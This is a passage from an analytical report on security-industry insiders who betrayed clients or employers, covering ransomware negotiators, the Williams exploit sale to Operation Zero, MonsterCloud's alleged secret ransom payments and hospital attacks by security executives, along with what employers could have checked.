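Clients could also tell their negotiators less, so that a corrupt one would have less to sell. Martino promised to report the hospitality company's maximum once he learned it, so he evidently didn't know it at the start. A client and its insurer could keep that figure to themselves and authorize one offer at a time. The negotiator would still learn something from each new offer, and an honest one might do worse without knowing how much higher later offers could go.

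Going without a negotiator is the more drastic response. Prosecutors warned in a sentencing memo that Goldberg and Martin's conduct "erodes that willingness" to hire experts at all, American Banker reported. The Meurs data suggest that a response firm doesn't improve the discount, but a victim may still badly need the rest of its work.

### Cases in Britain and South Korea

Ashley Liles, an IT security analyst at a company in Oxford, England, tried to divert a ransom to himself after the company was attacked in February 2018. While working with colleagues and the police on the response, he secretly accessed a board member's email and changed the payment details in the attackers' message so that any ransom would go to him. He also posed as the attackers in emails pressing the company to pay, but it never did.

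Liles denied the crime for five years. He pleaded guilty in May 2023 to blackmail and to unauthorized computer access with intent to commit other offenses, and in July a judge sentenced him to three years and seven months in prison.

Liles's plan could have left his employer worse off than an inflated ransom would have. Martino's clients at least paid the people who held the decryption tool. If Liles had succeeded, his company would have paid him instead, and the real attackers would still have been waiting for their money. His scheme was also easier to prevent. A second person checking the payment details against the original demand might have exposed him, whereas Martino did not need to redirect the payment.

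South Korean prosecutors charged the head and an employee of a data-recovery firm with extortion in November 2023. They accused the pair of working with the attackers behind Magniber, ransomware that often hit individuals and small businesses. The attackers allegedly gave the firm information that helped it attract their victims as customers, and the firm then charged those victims to restore their files.

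The alleged collusion sets this case apart from that of MonsterCloud, a Florida recovery firm. *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers* (Greig, 2026) reports that the firm's owner faces charges of secretly paying ransoms and overbilling clients. The owner has not been convicted.

The South Korean prosecutors counted about 730 victims, who paid roughly 2.6 billion won, or $2 million. The average was less than $3,000 each, compared with about $15 million for Martino's clients. A person who loses family photos or a small shop's accounts is unlikely to have a lawyer or an insurer monitoring the recovery firm, and may never find out that the firm had an arrangement with the attackers.

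## Exploit developers who sold their employer's tools

Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole at least eight exploit components from the US defense contractor he worked for and sold them to a Russian broker called Operation Zero. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge in Washington, DC, sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

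For the last ten months of the thefts, Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the unit that made the tools. When Trenchant learned that some of its code had leaked, it had him oversee the inquiry.

### What Trenchant makes, and for whom

Trenchant belongs to L3Harris, which formed it in 2018 from two small firms it had bought, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Its staff develop exploits for widely used software. Azimuth was already well known in the industry for a tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, from journalist Kim Zetter's news site Zero Day. The components Williams stole were meant only for the US government and select allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

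Governments buy from such firms even when they have skilled hackers of their own. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) argues that government agencies can't easily share exploits because they use them so differently. The National Security Agency wants its exploits to stay secret for years, so it doesn't want to lend them to an agency that might expose them in a brief operation. The FBI may have to defend its methods in court, so it has to accept more openness. Many smaller agencies have a legitimate use for exploits but lack the people to develop them.

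Williams had worked for one of Trenchant's predecessors since 2016. He moved to its Washington office in 2023 and became general manager in October 2024. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, which protected it against outsiders. Williams was a "super user" of that network and could see all its activity and data, including the hacking tools.

### What a stolen exploit sold for

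Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a Russian company owned by Sergey Zelenyuk. It buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the company offered rewards for exploits of US-built software. In September 2023, Operation Zero advertised between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits and said the end customer was a "non-NATO country".

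Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022, using the name John Taylor. It isn't clear whether Operation Zero ever learned who he was or where he worked. He signed a separate written contract for each tool, and the terms of three are public, mostly through Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025):

| Stolen tool | Date of contract | Agreed price | Known terms |
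|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | April 2022 | About $240,000 | More to follow once the buyer had confirmed that it worked, and for any updates |
| Item 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | In line with the rewards the broker had advertised that September |
| Item 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |

Under the contracts, the buyer generally had to make a first payment after checking that the code worked, and later payments if it kept working. In one contract, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. Support can mean adapting an exploit after the software's maker changes or repairs the targeted program.

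Paying in stages protects the buyer, because an exploit can become useless overnight if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Suppose each later payment in the $500,000 contract depended on the exploit still working. If the exploit had an 80% chance of surviving until the second payment, and the same chance again of lasting from there to the third, the contract was worth $300,000 + $80,000 + $64,000, or $444,000 on average. With a 50% chance each time, it was worth $375,000. The seller bears that risk, which gives him a reason to keep the flaw quiet and to repair the exploit when it breaks. A broker has few other ways to hold a stranger with a false name to a bargain.

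Williams was promised more than $4 million in total under the eight contracts. If the total was close to that, the five tools whose prices aren't public averaged about $250,000 each, so the $2 million sale was unusually large.

Williams collected much less than he was promised. The Justice Department says he received $1.3 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that the court papers describe upfront payments "in excess of" that amount, so he may have received more. If $1.3 million is about right, the broker paid less than half of what it promised for Item 2, since $300,000 of the money was for Item 8. Some exploits may have stopped working before the later payments were due. The FBI also caught Williams before the final payment for Item 8, scheduled for September 2025.

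### What the theft cost Trenchant

The usual figure for Trenchant's loss, $35 million, came from Williams. He told FBI agents that he thought just two of the eight tools, Items 1 and 3, were worth about that much. The Justice Department says he admitted causing a loss of $35 million, and some officials have used the figure as the value of everything he stole. If his estimate for the two tools was sound, all eight must have been worth more.

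Nobody outside the case can check the estimate because Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court their evidence of the damage under seal. Williams's lawyer complained that prosecutors had provided a summary of the losses only a day before the sentencing hearing, too late to question it properly.

Williams's plea agreement required him to pay $1.3 million in restitution, but prosecutors wanted $35 million. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the court canceled a closed hearing on the damages and ordered him to pay the two companies another $10 million, for a total of $11.3 million. The court gave no public explanation, so it's hard to tell whether it doubted the higher figure or chose the amount for another reason.

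Even $10 million is more than twice what Operation Zero promised him. The gap isn't very surprising, because Trenchant can sell one exploit to several governments, and its prices have to cover the cost of finding the flaw, including research that led nowhere. A thief has no such costs and makes a profit at almost any price. Since Williams took only copies, Trenchant's loss came from competition and the greater risk of exposure. Each new group that uses an exploit makes it more likely that someone will notice an attack and report the flaw, and once the flaw is fixed, the exploit is useless to every customer.

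### The inquiry Williams oversaw

In October 2024, the month of Williams's promotion, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's code. Trenchant confirmed that a vendor outside the United States was selling part of one of Trenchant's products and opened an internal inquiry. A trusted company investigator conducted it under Williams's supervision.

The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had "improperly accessed the internet from an air-gapped device", one meant to stay offline. Trenchant gave these findings to the FBI in November. As far as anyone has shown, the company was right that no outsider had broken in. That should have shifted suspicion to people with legitimate access to the code, and few had more access than Williams.

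These details come from court papers, as reported by Zero Day. Most of the account of what happened next to a Trenchant developer comes from the developer himself, who spoke anonymously to the news site TechCrunch. In February 2025, he said, the company called him to its London office for what he expected to be a team-building exercise. Instead, Williams told him on a video call that Trenchant suspected him of working for another company and was suspending him during an investigation. Trenchant took his devices and later fired him.

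The developer says Williams never told him why he was dismissed. He heard from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He denies it, and says he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome. He told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat.

Zero Day suggests that Williams may have steered the blame toward the developer. He had a motive and the authority to do it. In their sentencing papers, however, prosecutors made the lesser accusation that he "stood idly by" while the company blamed a subordinate for Williams's conduct. The public record doesn't settle whether he also planted the suspicion. The prosecutors' account largely supports the developer's claim of innocence, assuming he is the subordinate they meant.

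It is also uncertain whether the developer is the "former employee" in the inquiry's findings. Trenchant reported those findings three months before it suspended him, so if the word "former" comes from the inquiry, it must refer to someone else. But prosecutors may have added the word when they described the findings a year later. It is also unknown whether any of the tools Williams sold were Chrome exploits.

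The thefts continued after the dismissal. In June 2025 Williams signed the contract for Item 8 and sent the code to Operation Zero. The same month, he bought a $1.5 million house in Washington with a $300,000 down payment.

On July 2, a few days after the sale, Williams met voluntarily with FBI agents. They discussed how someone might have taken the code without setting off an alarm, and he described the method he thought most likely. He later admitted that he had used exactly that method.

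The second interview took place at Trenchant's offices on August 6. Williams kept up the pretense for about an hour, until the agents showed him records of his payments and copies of his contracts. He then confessed, and Trenchant fired him that day. The U.S. Department of Justice says he continued dealing with the broker after the FBI first interviewed him. This probably refers to the payments, since the last known sale came before that interview.

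Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case, as CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes. But Trenchant's head was a poor choice to oversee the leak inquiry, because it had to consider everyone who could reach the code, including the person supervising it. Having a unit's head oversee such an inquiry is natural and would usually be harmless. L3Harris could have chosen someone outside Trenchant with no access to the tools. That person might also have asked harder questions before the company dismissed a developer who said he couldn't have taken what he was suspected of taking.

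### "Least likely to create harm"

Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020 and was burned out when he began selling exploits. His wife described a growing workload and the strain of supporting staff through a restructuring. His brother said that Williams, the family's only earner, had spoken of serious financial pressure. Williams accepted that his mental state hadn't caused his crimes but offered it as an explanation for his poor judgment.

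Prosecutors responded mainly by pointing to Williams's income. Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. They said any money troubles came from his taste for luxury, and that he had spent about $1.3 million on indulgences, more than half of it on vacations. His lawyer replied that Williams was trying to make up for time his job kept him away from his wife and children.

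The prosecutors have the stronger case on money. Someone who earns as much as Williams did can still feel short of money, but the broker's payments increased his income by more than half, and he wasn't using them to escape poverty. The forfeiture list in the charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), includes 22 watches, seven of them replicas.

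Williams's lawyer also argued that Williams had access to all of Trenchant's products but sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm". The lawyer added that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, that Operation Zero had private as well as government customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the tools would reach the Russian state.

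The last point has some merit, because the government charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, not with espionage. But he almost certainly realized that Russia might well get the tools, since Operation Zero advertised the Russian government as a customer. Prosecutors said he chose the broker because it paid the most.

Williams's claim that he picked the least harmful tools is harder to judge, because prosecutors have never said publicly what software the tools attacked. They called the exploits "incredibly powerful" and said that a buyer could potentially have used them to get into millions of devices. The prices also count against his claim, since a broker that offers $2 million for a tool presumably expects its customers to get a lot of use out of it, although a tool can be valuable without being especially harmful. Once he had sold a tool, he had no say in who used it or against whom.

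Prosecutors asked for nine years in prison, out of a maximum of 20 for the two counts. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to seven years and three months. She said that stealing from a company that sells such software to governments "necessarily implicates national security", and noted that he had acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of the United States and Australia. He faces deportation to Australia after his release.

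### Tools that outlast the arrest

After Williams confessed, Operation Zero could still use and resell the exploits he had sold, and a buyer didn't need to be able to write an exploit to use one. By contrast, arresting someone who breaks into companies generally stops that person's attacks. Martino could leak to BlackCat only while he was in the negotiation, and each client's secrets lost most of their value once the client had paid.

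Williams told the FBI that he had recognized code "he wrote and sold" to Operation Zero being used by a broker in South Korea. The wording suggests that he had written some of the stolen code himself, though it belonged to his employer. After recognizing the code, he sold the Russians at least one more tool. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it hasn't named, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). When Williams pleaded guilty, a US attorney said that attackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims, but prosecutors have not publicly identified any.

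A company can't recall an exploit after an employee has sold it. The surest way to disable every copy is for the software's maker to fix the flaw, but that also makes the exploit useless to the firm that developed it and the governments that bought it. A firm in Trenchant's position therefore has to either report the flaw and lose its product, or keep quiet and leave everyone who uses the software exposed. Its government customers may have strong views about which it should do. Because prosecutors haven't named the software, outsiders can't check whether the flaws used by the exploits Williams sold have since been fixed.

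Exploits can keep working after a fix is released because many people are slow to update their devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone hacking kit that at least three parties used in 2025: first a surveillance company's customer, then a suspected Russian espionage group targeting Ukrainians, and finally criminals in China seeking money. The newest iPhone software the kit could attack dated from December 2023, so its victims in 2025 hadn't updated their phones for a year or more.

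Researchers think the Coruna kit may have started as a US-built capability, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it, as Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* recounts. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that Williams sold it. Google says it doesn't know how the kit spread, and its account mentions neither Williams nor Trenchant. Someone else could have leaked it, or a legitimate customer could have lost control of it.

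On the day of the sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and several associates. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) explains that the sanctions block their U.S. property and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with them. The sanctions also cover a company Zelenyuk set up in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks. Zero Day reports that this was the government's first use of a law that allows sanctions on foreigners who knowingly benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets.

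The US government believes that one of the associates, Oleg Kucherov, is a member of Trickbot, a cybercrime gang responsible for ransomware attacks on American hospitals, and accuses him of giving Zelenyuk material support. His alleged ties to both suggest that the market for government-grade exploits and the ransomware business aren't entirely separate, though they don't show that Trickbot received any of Williams's tools. Sanctions don't require a conviction. They will probably do more to deter Operation Zero's foreign customers and suppliers than to stop it from selling to the Russian government.

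### Leaving exploits to private firms

According to Zero Day, earlier sellers of hacking tools to governments outside NATO were generally independent researchers who sold their own work to countries that cooperate with the United States, such as Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Williams was a senior executive who sold his employer's work to a supplier of the Russian government.

Uren considers the leak almost as serious as one from an intelligence agency in the Five Eyes, the partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some activists have responded by questioning whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren thinks excluding companies would go too far. He argues that governments couldn't realistically do all the work themselves, and that their own agencies, though perhaps less likely to leak, aren't perfectly secure either. He expects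 governments to press contractors for stricter personnel security instead.

Dropping private suppliers would be a drastic response to one dishonest executive. Stricter staff checks might not have helped with Williams, who had worked for an Australian intelligence agency before he joined the industry. Tighter limits on what any one person could copy, however senior, might have done more.

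## Owners of security firms who deceived or attacked to win business

Zohar Pinhasi owned MonsterCloud, a Florida firm that offered to recover files for ransomware victims. Prosecutors accuse him of telling clients that MonsterCloud could unlock their files with its own technology while he secretly paid the attackers for the keys. He has pleaded not guilty.

Pinhasi faces two counts of wire fraud (using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money) and one count of conspiracy to commit it. Prosecutors allege that he lied to clients about paying ransoms, but they don't accuse him of breaking into anyone's computers. Paying a ransom is generally not a crime in the United States, and firms such as Coveware do it openly for their clients.

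### What MonsterCloud allegedly sold

MonsterCloud charged its clients more than $19 million and paid attackers more than $8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026). Kapko (2026), in *Ransomware recovery CEO indicted after allegedly paying hackers and pocketing millions*, adds that the money came from hundreds of clients over five years ending in 2023. As he summarizes the indictment, a typical sale went like this:

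1. The client paid an exploratory fee of $2,500 to $10,000.
2. Pinhasi or an employee collected the ransom note and a few of the encrypted files.
3. In many cases, Pinhasi sent those files to the attackers, who unlocked them.
4. He showed the client the unlocked files as proof that MonsterCloud could do the job.
5. The client signed up for a full recovery, which could cost twice the ransom or more.

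If the indictment is right, some clients paid thousands of dollars for a demonstration that attackers often give for nothing.

In the August 2023 example that prosecutors highlight, Pinhasi paid a ransom of about $8,200 and charged the client about $150,000, or 18 times as much. Across all clients, however, MonsterCloud's fees came to only about 2.4 times the ransoms it paid, which left roughly $11 million before salaries and other costs.

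The $11 million is only a rough measure of what clients lost, because many would have had to pay someone to deal with the attackers and restore their files. But some hired MonsterCloud because they had decided not to give criminals any money, and overcharging is not their main complaint. The police chief of Trumann, Arkansas, called spending taxpayers' money on a ransom "the nuclear option" and said he chose MonsterCloud to avoid it.

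### Pinhasi's answer

Pinhasi entered his plea in a federal court in Brooklyn on October 7, 2026, and the court released him on a $2 million bond. Kapko reports that a judge postponed the case for a month because the lawyers were negotiating a possible plea deal. Such negotiations are not an admission of guilt. Pinhasi's lawyer did not immediately respond to Kapko's request for comment.

Pinhasi gave his fullest defense in 2019 to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, for Dudley and Kao's *The Trade Secret*. He said that MonsterCloud's methods varied from case to case and were a trade secret, and that the company never promised clients any particular method. He declined to say whether it paid ransoms.

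MonsterCloud's contracts give this defense some support. Its contract with the Trumann police said the firm would try "communicating with the cyber attacker" if it had exhausted every way of decrypting the files directly. Prosecutors reply that contacting the attackers was often Pinhasi's first step. The company's website also undercuts his defense, because it offered recovery "without succumbing to ransom demands". *Ransomware recovery firm boss charged with secretly paying attackers and overcharging victims* (Markovic, 2026) quotes an exchange from May 2019 in which a paid MonsterCloud spokesperson asked whether the company really had its own decryption software. Pinhasi allegedly replied that it had no proprietary technology for decryption. If the message is genuine, it casts doubt on the claim that he was protecting a trade secret.

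### Years of public warnings

Security researchers had good evidence against MonsterCloud almost ten years before the indictment. In December 2016, Fabian Wosar of Emsisoft and a colleague wrote ransomware, infected one of their own computers with it, and asked several recovery firms for help, posing as a victim who didn't want to pay. They gave each firm a ransom note with a different identification code. The firms said they could decrypt the files, but the imaginary attacker's inbox then received anonymous offers to pay. Wosar used the codes to trace these offers to MonsterCloud, Proven Data of New York, and other firms.

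This was a strong test because the researchers controlled both ends of the transaction and knew no other key existed. But it covered only one incident per firm, and Pinhasi told ProPublica he couldn't remember it. Other stings had similar results. The Israeli security company Check Point caught a Russian firm, Dr. Shifro, in 2018, and Wosar caught another company in 2019, as ProPublica's *Sting Catches Another Ransomware Firm* describes.

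Coveware's *Beware of Dishonest Ransomware Recovery firms* (2018) called such businesses "ransomware payment mills" and said they made up a surprisingly large global market. Coveware competes with these firms and had a commercial reason to make these claims, but the stings support its description of how the firms worked.

Dudley and Kao obtained a January 2018 FBI affidavit concluding that Proven Data had unlocked an Alaska real estate broker's files only by paying the ransom. The broker said the firm had claimed to have its own software. Proven Data's chief executive said he regretted that the client felt misled and that the firm had since become open about payments. Authorities had not publicly charged anyone at Proven Data when the article appeared.

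Dudley (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims* that the indictment of Pinhasi mirrors the 2019 findings. The alleged scheme ran until 2023, so most of it took place after ProPublica had described it in detail. The publicity evidently didn't reach enough victims when they needed it. Trumann's IT manager had found MonsterCloud through Google while "frantically looking" for a solution, and people in that position may not look past the first page of results. An insured victim would more likely have called the insurer's hotline and been offered a firm from its panel.

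### Attacking a hospital to find customers

Vikas Singla helped run Securolytics, an Atlanta company that sold network security to health-care organizations. In September 2018 he attacked Gwinnett Medical Center, which had hospitals in two Georgia towns. He disabled more than 200 handheld phones and took data on about 300 patients from a device connected to a mammogram machine. Hospital printers then printed the data with the message "We Own You", and a Twitter account published patients' details in 43 posts.

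NetSec.news' *COO of Cybersecurity Company Pleads Guilty to Attack on Georgia Hospitals* reports that Securolytics mentioned the attack in messages to potential customers, but that doesn't show that anyone else at the company knew who was behind it. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Atlanta alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Operating Officer of network security company charged with cyberattack* that Singla acted partly for personal gain. He was chief operating officer, so he may have had an honest boss or honest owners above him.

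A grand jury indicted Singla in June 2021, and he pleaded guilty in November 2023 to one count of intentional damage to a protected computer, according to The HIPAA Journal's *IT Security Company COO Pleads Guilty to Conducting Cyberattack to Win Business*. On June 17, 2024, a judge sentenced him to two years of home detention. Becker's Hospital Review's *IT security exec sentenced for cyberattack on Georgia hospital* reports that he had already paid more than $800,000 in restitution. His lawyers called his conduct "extremely reckless and potentially dangerous" but asked the court to consider his medical condition and charity work, according to *Cybersecurity Exec Sentenced in Medical Center Hacking* (DeFord, 2024).

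### A break-in followed by a resume

Prosecutors say Nicholas Kloster entered a health club in the Kansas City area shortly before midnight on April 26, 2024, and emailed one of its owners the next day to pitch his services. He wrote that he had got into the club's computer system, claimed to have helped more than 30 local businesses, and attached his resume. Staff found that his membership fee had fallen to $1 a month. A few weeks later, he allegedly posted a screenshot online that seemed to show him controlling the club's security cameras. A chat window in it contained the message "how to get a company to use your security service".

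These details come from the indictment, as summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *KC Man Indicted for Computer Hacking*. The indictment also accused Kloster of entering a closed area of a nonprofit's offices that May and getting into its network, which cost the nonprofit more than $5,000 to fix.

He pleaded guilty in June 2025 to causing reckless damage to the nonprofit's computer, which carries up to five years in prison. There appears to be no public report of his sentence. The admissions described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *KC Man Pleads Guilty for Computer Hacking* (2025) concern only the nonprofit, while the evidence that he hacked to advertise comes mainly from the health club. That motive is plausible, given the resume, but it remains an allegation. Some coverage, including SecurityWeek's *Man Who Hacked Organizations to Advertise Security Services Pleads Guilty*,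 nevertheless treats the plea as confirming it.

It's also doubtful that Kloster had a security firm. The announcements don't name one, and he was working for a third company in March and April 2024. He allegedly used that company's credit card for personal purchases, including a device advertised as a hacking tool.

### A charge with no stated motive

Jeffrey Bowie, who ran a small Oklahoma security company called Veritaco, faces state charges over malware on a computer at St. Anthony Hospital in Oklahoma City. Police say an employee saw him using a staff-only computer, and that the hospital later found a program on it designed to take screenshots every 20 minutes and send them elsewhere. This account comes from the police and their affidavit, as reported in *Oklahoma City man arrested for installing malware onto hospital computers* (Fisher, 2025).

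The incident allegedly took place in August 2024, and police arrested Bowie in April 2025. He faces two counts under Oklahoma's Computer Crimes Act. TechNadu's *Cybersecurity Firm Owner Faces Malware-Installation Allegations at US Hospital* reports that he disputed the allegations on LinkedIn, and the hospital's owner says nobody gained unauthorized access to patient data. No outcome seems to have been reported.

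The police account gives no business motive for Bowie, though Singla's case might suggest that he wanted to frighten the hospital into hiring him. He reportedly told staff that he was visiting a relative who was having surgery. His case is included here only because the accused ran a security company.

### Making money from fear

Honest security companies also do better when their customers are frightened. A large attack in the news increases sales, and a response firm earns money only when somebody's network fails. There is nothing sinister about this as long as the company can't cause the attacks itself and its customers can tell whether its work fixed the problem.

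Singla could create demand for security services by attacking a hospital, but this was a poor way to find customers, even ignoring the risk of prison. An attack on one hospital frightens others into calling a security company they already know, so Securolytics could expect only a small share of any new business. Dark Reading's *Inside Job* says the plan didn't work.

MonsterCloud's clients had a different problem. They could check that their files were back, but not whether an engineer had broken the encryption or the firm had bought a key. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge it properly even after using it. A client who believes engineers did the work may find $150,000 reasonable, but an intermediary who openly passed on an $8,200 ransom would have had trouble charging $141,800 for doing so. The negotiators' fees described earlier can also give a firm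 bad incentives, but at least the client knows a ransom is being paid.

Deceiving clients also brings in money from each new client, whereas an attack meant to attract business may bring in none. That may partly explain why MonsterCloud lasted for years while the break-ins were short and rather clumsy, though four cases are too few to say much about such schemes in general.

Owners who cheat their clients can also collect the proceeds through ordinary invoices. Martino, an employee, needed a gang to pay him in secret, and those payments gave investigators something to find. Employees who become suspicious of an owner can't report him to a boss, so they have to go to the police, talk to a journalist or leave. Jonathan Storfer dealt with attackers for Proven Data and described his way of handling clients who didn't ask about ransoms as "a lie by omission". He eventually quit and spoke to ProPublica.

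### What customers could have checked

Much of the doubtful information about MonsterCloud was available to the public by 2019:

| Claim or credential | What Dudley and Kao found |
|---|---|
| Pinhasi said he had led MonsterCloud since 2003 | Florida records show that the company began ten years later |
| Four local law enforcement agencies praised it | At least two did so in return for free work, and the three that ProPublica reached all believed that MonsterCloud hadn't paid a ransom |
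| A former deputy director of the FBI endorsed it | MonsterCloud paid him through a speakers' bureau, Pinhasi wrote the script, and he understood that the firm paid ransoms |
| It displayed 58 five-star reviews | About half dated from the same period, and some of the reviewers had also praised a nearby skin-care business with the same marketing director |
| Its expert "Zack Green" had a long list of titles | The name was an alias, and security experts said the titles weren't real industry qualifications |

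Some of these findings have innocent explanations. Pinhasi co-founded a different computer company in 2003 and may have been counting from then. He said the reviews arrived together because MonsterCloud had emailed its clients asking for them, although the firm removed the reviews from its website after ProPublica's questions. He defended the aliases as protection against criminals. Prosecutors now list "Zack Green" as one of Pinhasi's own aliases, so a Texas sheriff's office impressed by Green may have been dealing with Pinhasi himself.

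A customer could have looked up the registration date and noticed the odd reviews in about an hour. Calling the references would have misled the customer, because the police departments had got their files back and sincerely believed that no ransom had been paid. A sheriff's deputy in Mississippi was recommending MonsterCloud to other victims once or twice a month. A firm that secretly pays ransoms should have plenty of satisfied clients, because paying usually gets the files back.

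Proven Data's website claimed a 97.2% success rate and displayed a Better Business Bureau rating and a symbol for compliance with health-privacy rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). A client could not have learned from any of these how the firm recovered files.

Asking the firm to explain its method worked better. In January 2019 Tim Anderson, an IT consultant in Houston, asked MonsterCloud about recovering a client's files. It quoted $2,500 for an analysis and up to $25,000 for the recovery, when the ransom was about $7,000. Anderson asked how it would unlock the files, got no technical explanation, and went elsewhere. His client paid the ransom through another firm.

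A customer without Anderson's knowledge could have asked an independent researcher whether a fix existed for that type of ransomware. Researchers generally release their fixes for free, though Wosar said they can usually find one only if the criminals have made a mistake. He and another analyst knew of no way to unlock the type that hit the Trumann police. An insurer or a police association with more time could have copied Wosar's sting to test a firm's conduct rather than rely on its claims.

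Similar checks would have revealed much less about the other three. Singla's company did real business in health care, and many honest vendors mention recent attacks in their sales emails. Until his indictment, a hospital had little reason to suspect that the person behind the Gwinnett attack worked for a vendor warning about it.

*Edmond cybersecurity CEO accused of planting malware on hospital computers* (2025) reports that Bowie listed himself as Veritaco's chief executive from August 2023, a year before the alleged offense. TechNadu gives the company's size as two to ten employees. A reviewer might reasonably want more references from such a young, small company, but most new security firms are similar. Kloster's claim to have helped more than 30 businesses would have been easier to test, by asking for a few of their names, but he had allegedly already broken in by the time he made it.

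## What employers checked, and how the offenders were found

DigitalMint says it ran background checks on its staff. In 2022 it hired Martino, who was already committing crimes, according to court records that CyberScoop cites. The company learned about him on April 3, 2025, when the Justice Department disclosed its investigation to the company, two years after he began leaking clients' secrets.

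The other security organizations didn't catch their offenders either. In all of the main cases, police or federal agents found them first. One employer outside the security industry, a contractor that supplied software to US government agencies, discovered on its own that an employee had been convicted almost ten years earlier, which it could have looked up before hiring him.

### Before the job or after it

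Martino's resume would have reassured most employers. CyberScoop reports that he had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, the incident response firm Tracepoint, and TRM Labs. TRM helps financial institutions and agencies such as the FBI investigate cryptocurrency fraud, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Employee of Chicago cybersecurity firm brokered $75m in ransom payments* (2026).

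It is less certain that his crimes came before the job. The proffer he signed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida puts both his work at DigitalMint and the group's first use of ransomware in 2022, without giving months. The Record's *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges* reports DigitalMint's claim that Martino and Martin were both involved in ransomware schemes before they joined. CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks* adds that the company says it didn't know this at the time.

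That version suits DigitalMint, since it implies that the men didn't turn to crime while working there. The U.S. Department of Justice lends it some support in Martin's case, saying that the firm hired him after the conspiracy had begun. It would help to know whether Martino, a colleague who was himself a criminal, recommended him, because a colleague's recommendation can count for more than a formal check.

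Van der Stap also says that most of his hacking came before his legitimate jobs, according to CyberMaterial's *Dutch Cybercriminal Sentenced* (2023). He has an obvious reason to present himself as leaving crime behind. He may have slowed down, but his crimes continued from August 2020 until his arrest in January 2023, and DIVD (2023), the Dutch disclosure institute where he volunteered, describes him as active there during the year before his arrest.

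Williams left Australian signals intelligence, joined one of Trenchant's predecessors in 2016, and signed his first known contract with the Russian broker in 2022. He seems to have been honest for those six years, and if so, no check at hiring could have found anything.

Whether a crime came before or after hiring matters less than you might expect, because a check at hiring can find an earlier crime only if somebody has already noticed it and connected it to the applicant. Nobody appears to have done that for Martino or van der Stap, so a check on either man would have shown an employer much the same thing as a check on Williams.

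### Who told the employer, and when

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the crime to the date the organization knew who was responsible. Where sources disagree about the start, the table gives both dates.

| Person and organization | Crime began | Before or after hiring | First outside warning | Organization knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martino, DigitalMint | 2022; client leaks from April 2023 | Before, according to court records | Justice Department, April 3, 2025 | April 3, 2025 | 27 to 39 months, or 24 from the first leak |
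| Martin, DigitalMint | 2022, or by May 2023 | Before, according to DigitalMint | Justice Department, June 17, 2025 | June 17, 2025 | At least 25 months |
| Goldberg, Sygnia | 2022, or by May 2023 | Unclear | Federal authorities, date unclear | Date unclear | Probably about two years or more |
| Van der Stap, Dutch disclosure institute | August 2020 | Mostly before, by his account | His arrest in January 2023 | By February 24, 2023 | About 30 months |
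| Williams, Trenchant | April 2022 | After | FBI, October 2024 | August 6, 2025 | 30 months to the warning, 40 to his name |
| Sohaib Akhter, government contractor | February 1, 2025, after a 2015 conviction | After, but convicted before | None known | By February 18, 2025 (the conviction only) | 17 days, or almost ten years from the conviction |

Sygnia told CyberScoop that it fired Goldberg "immediately upon learning of the situation", and has said nothing else publicly about the timing. The Record reported that DigitalMint fired Martino in June 2025, but it probably confused Martino with Martin. DigitalMint's chief executive says the company fired Martino the day after the Justice Department called.

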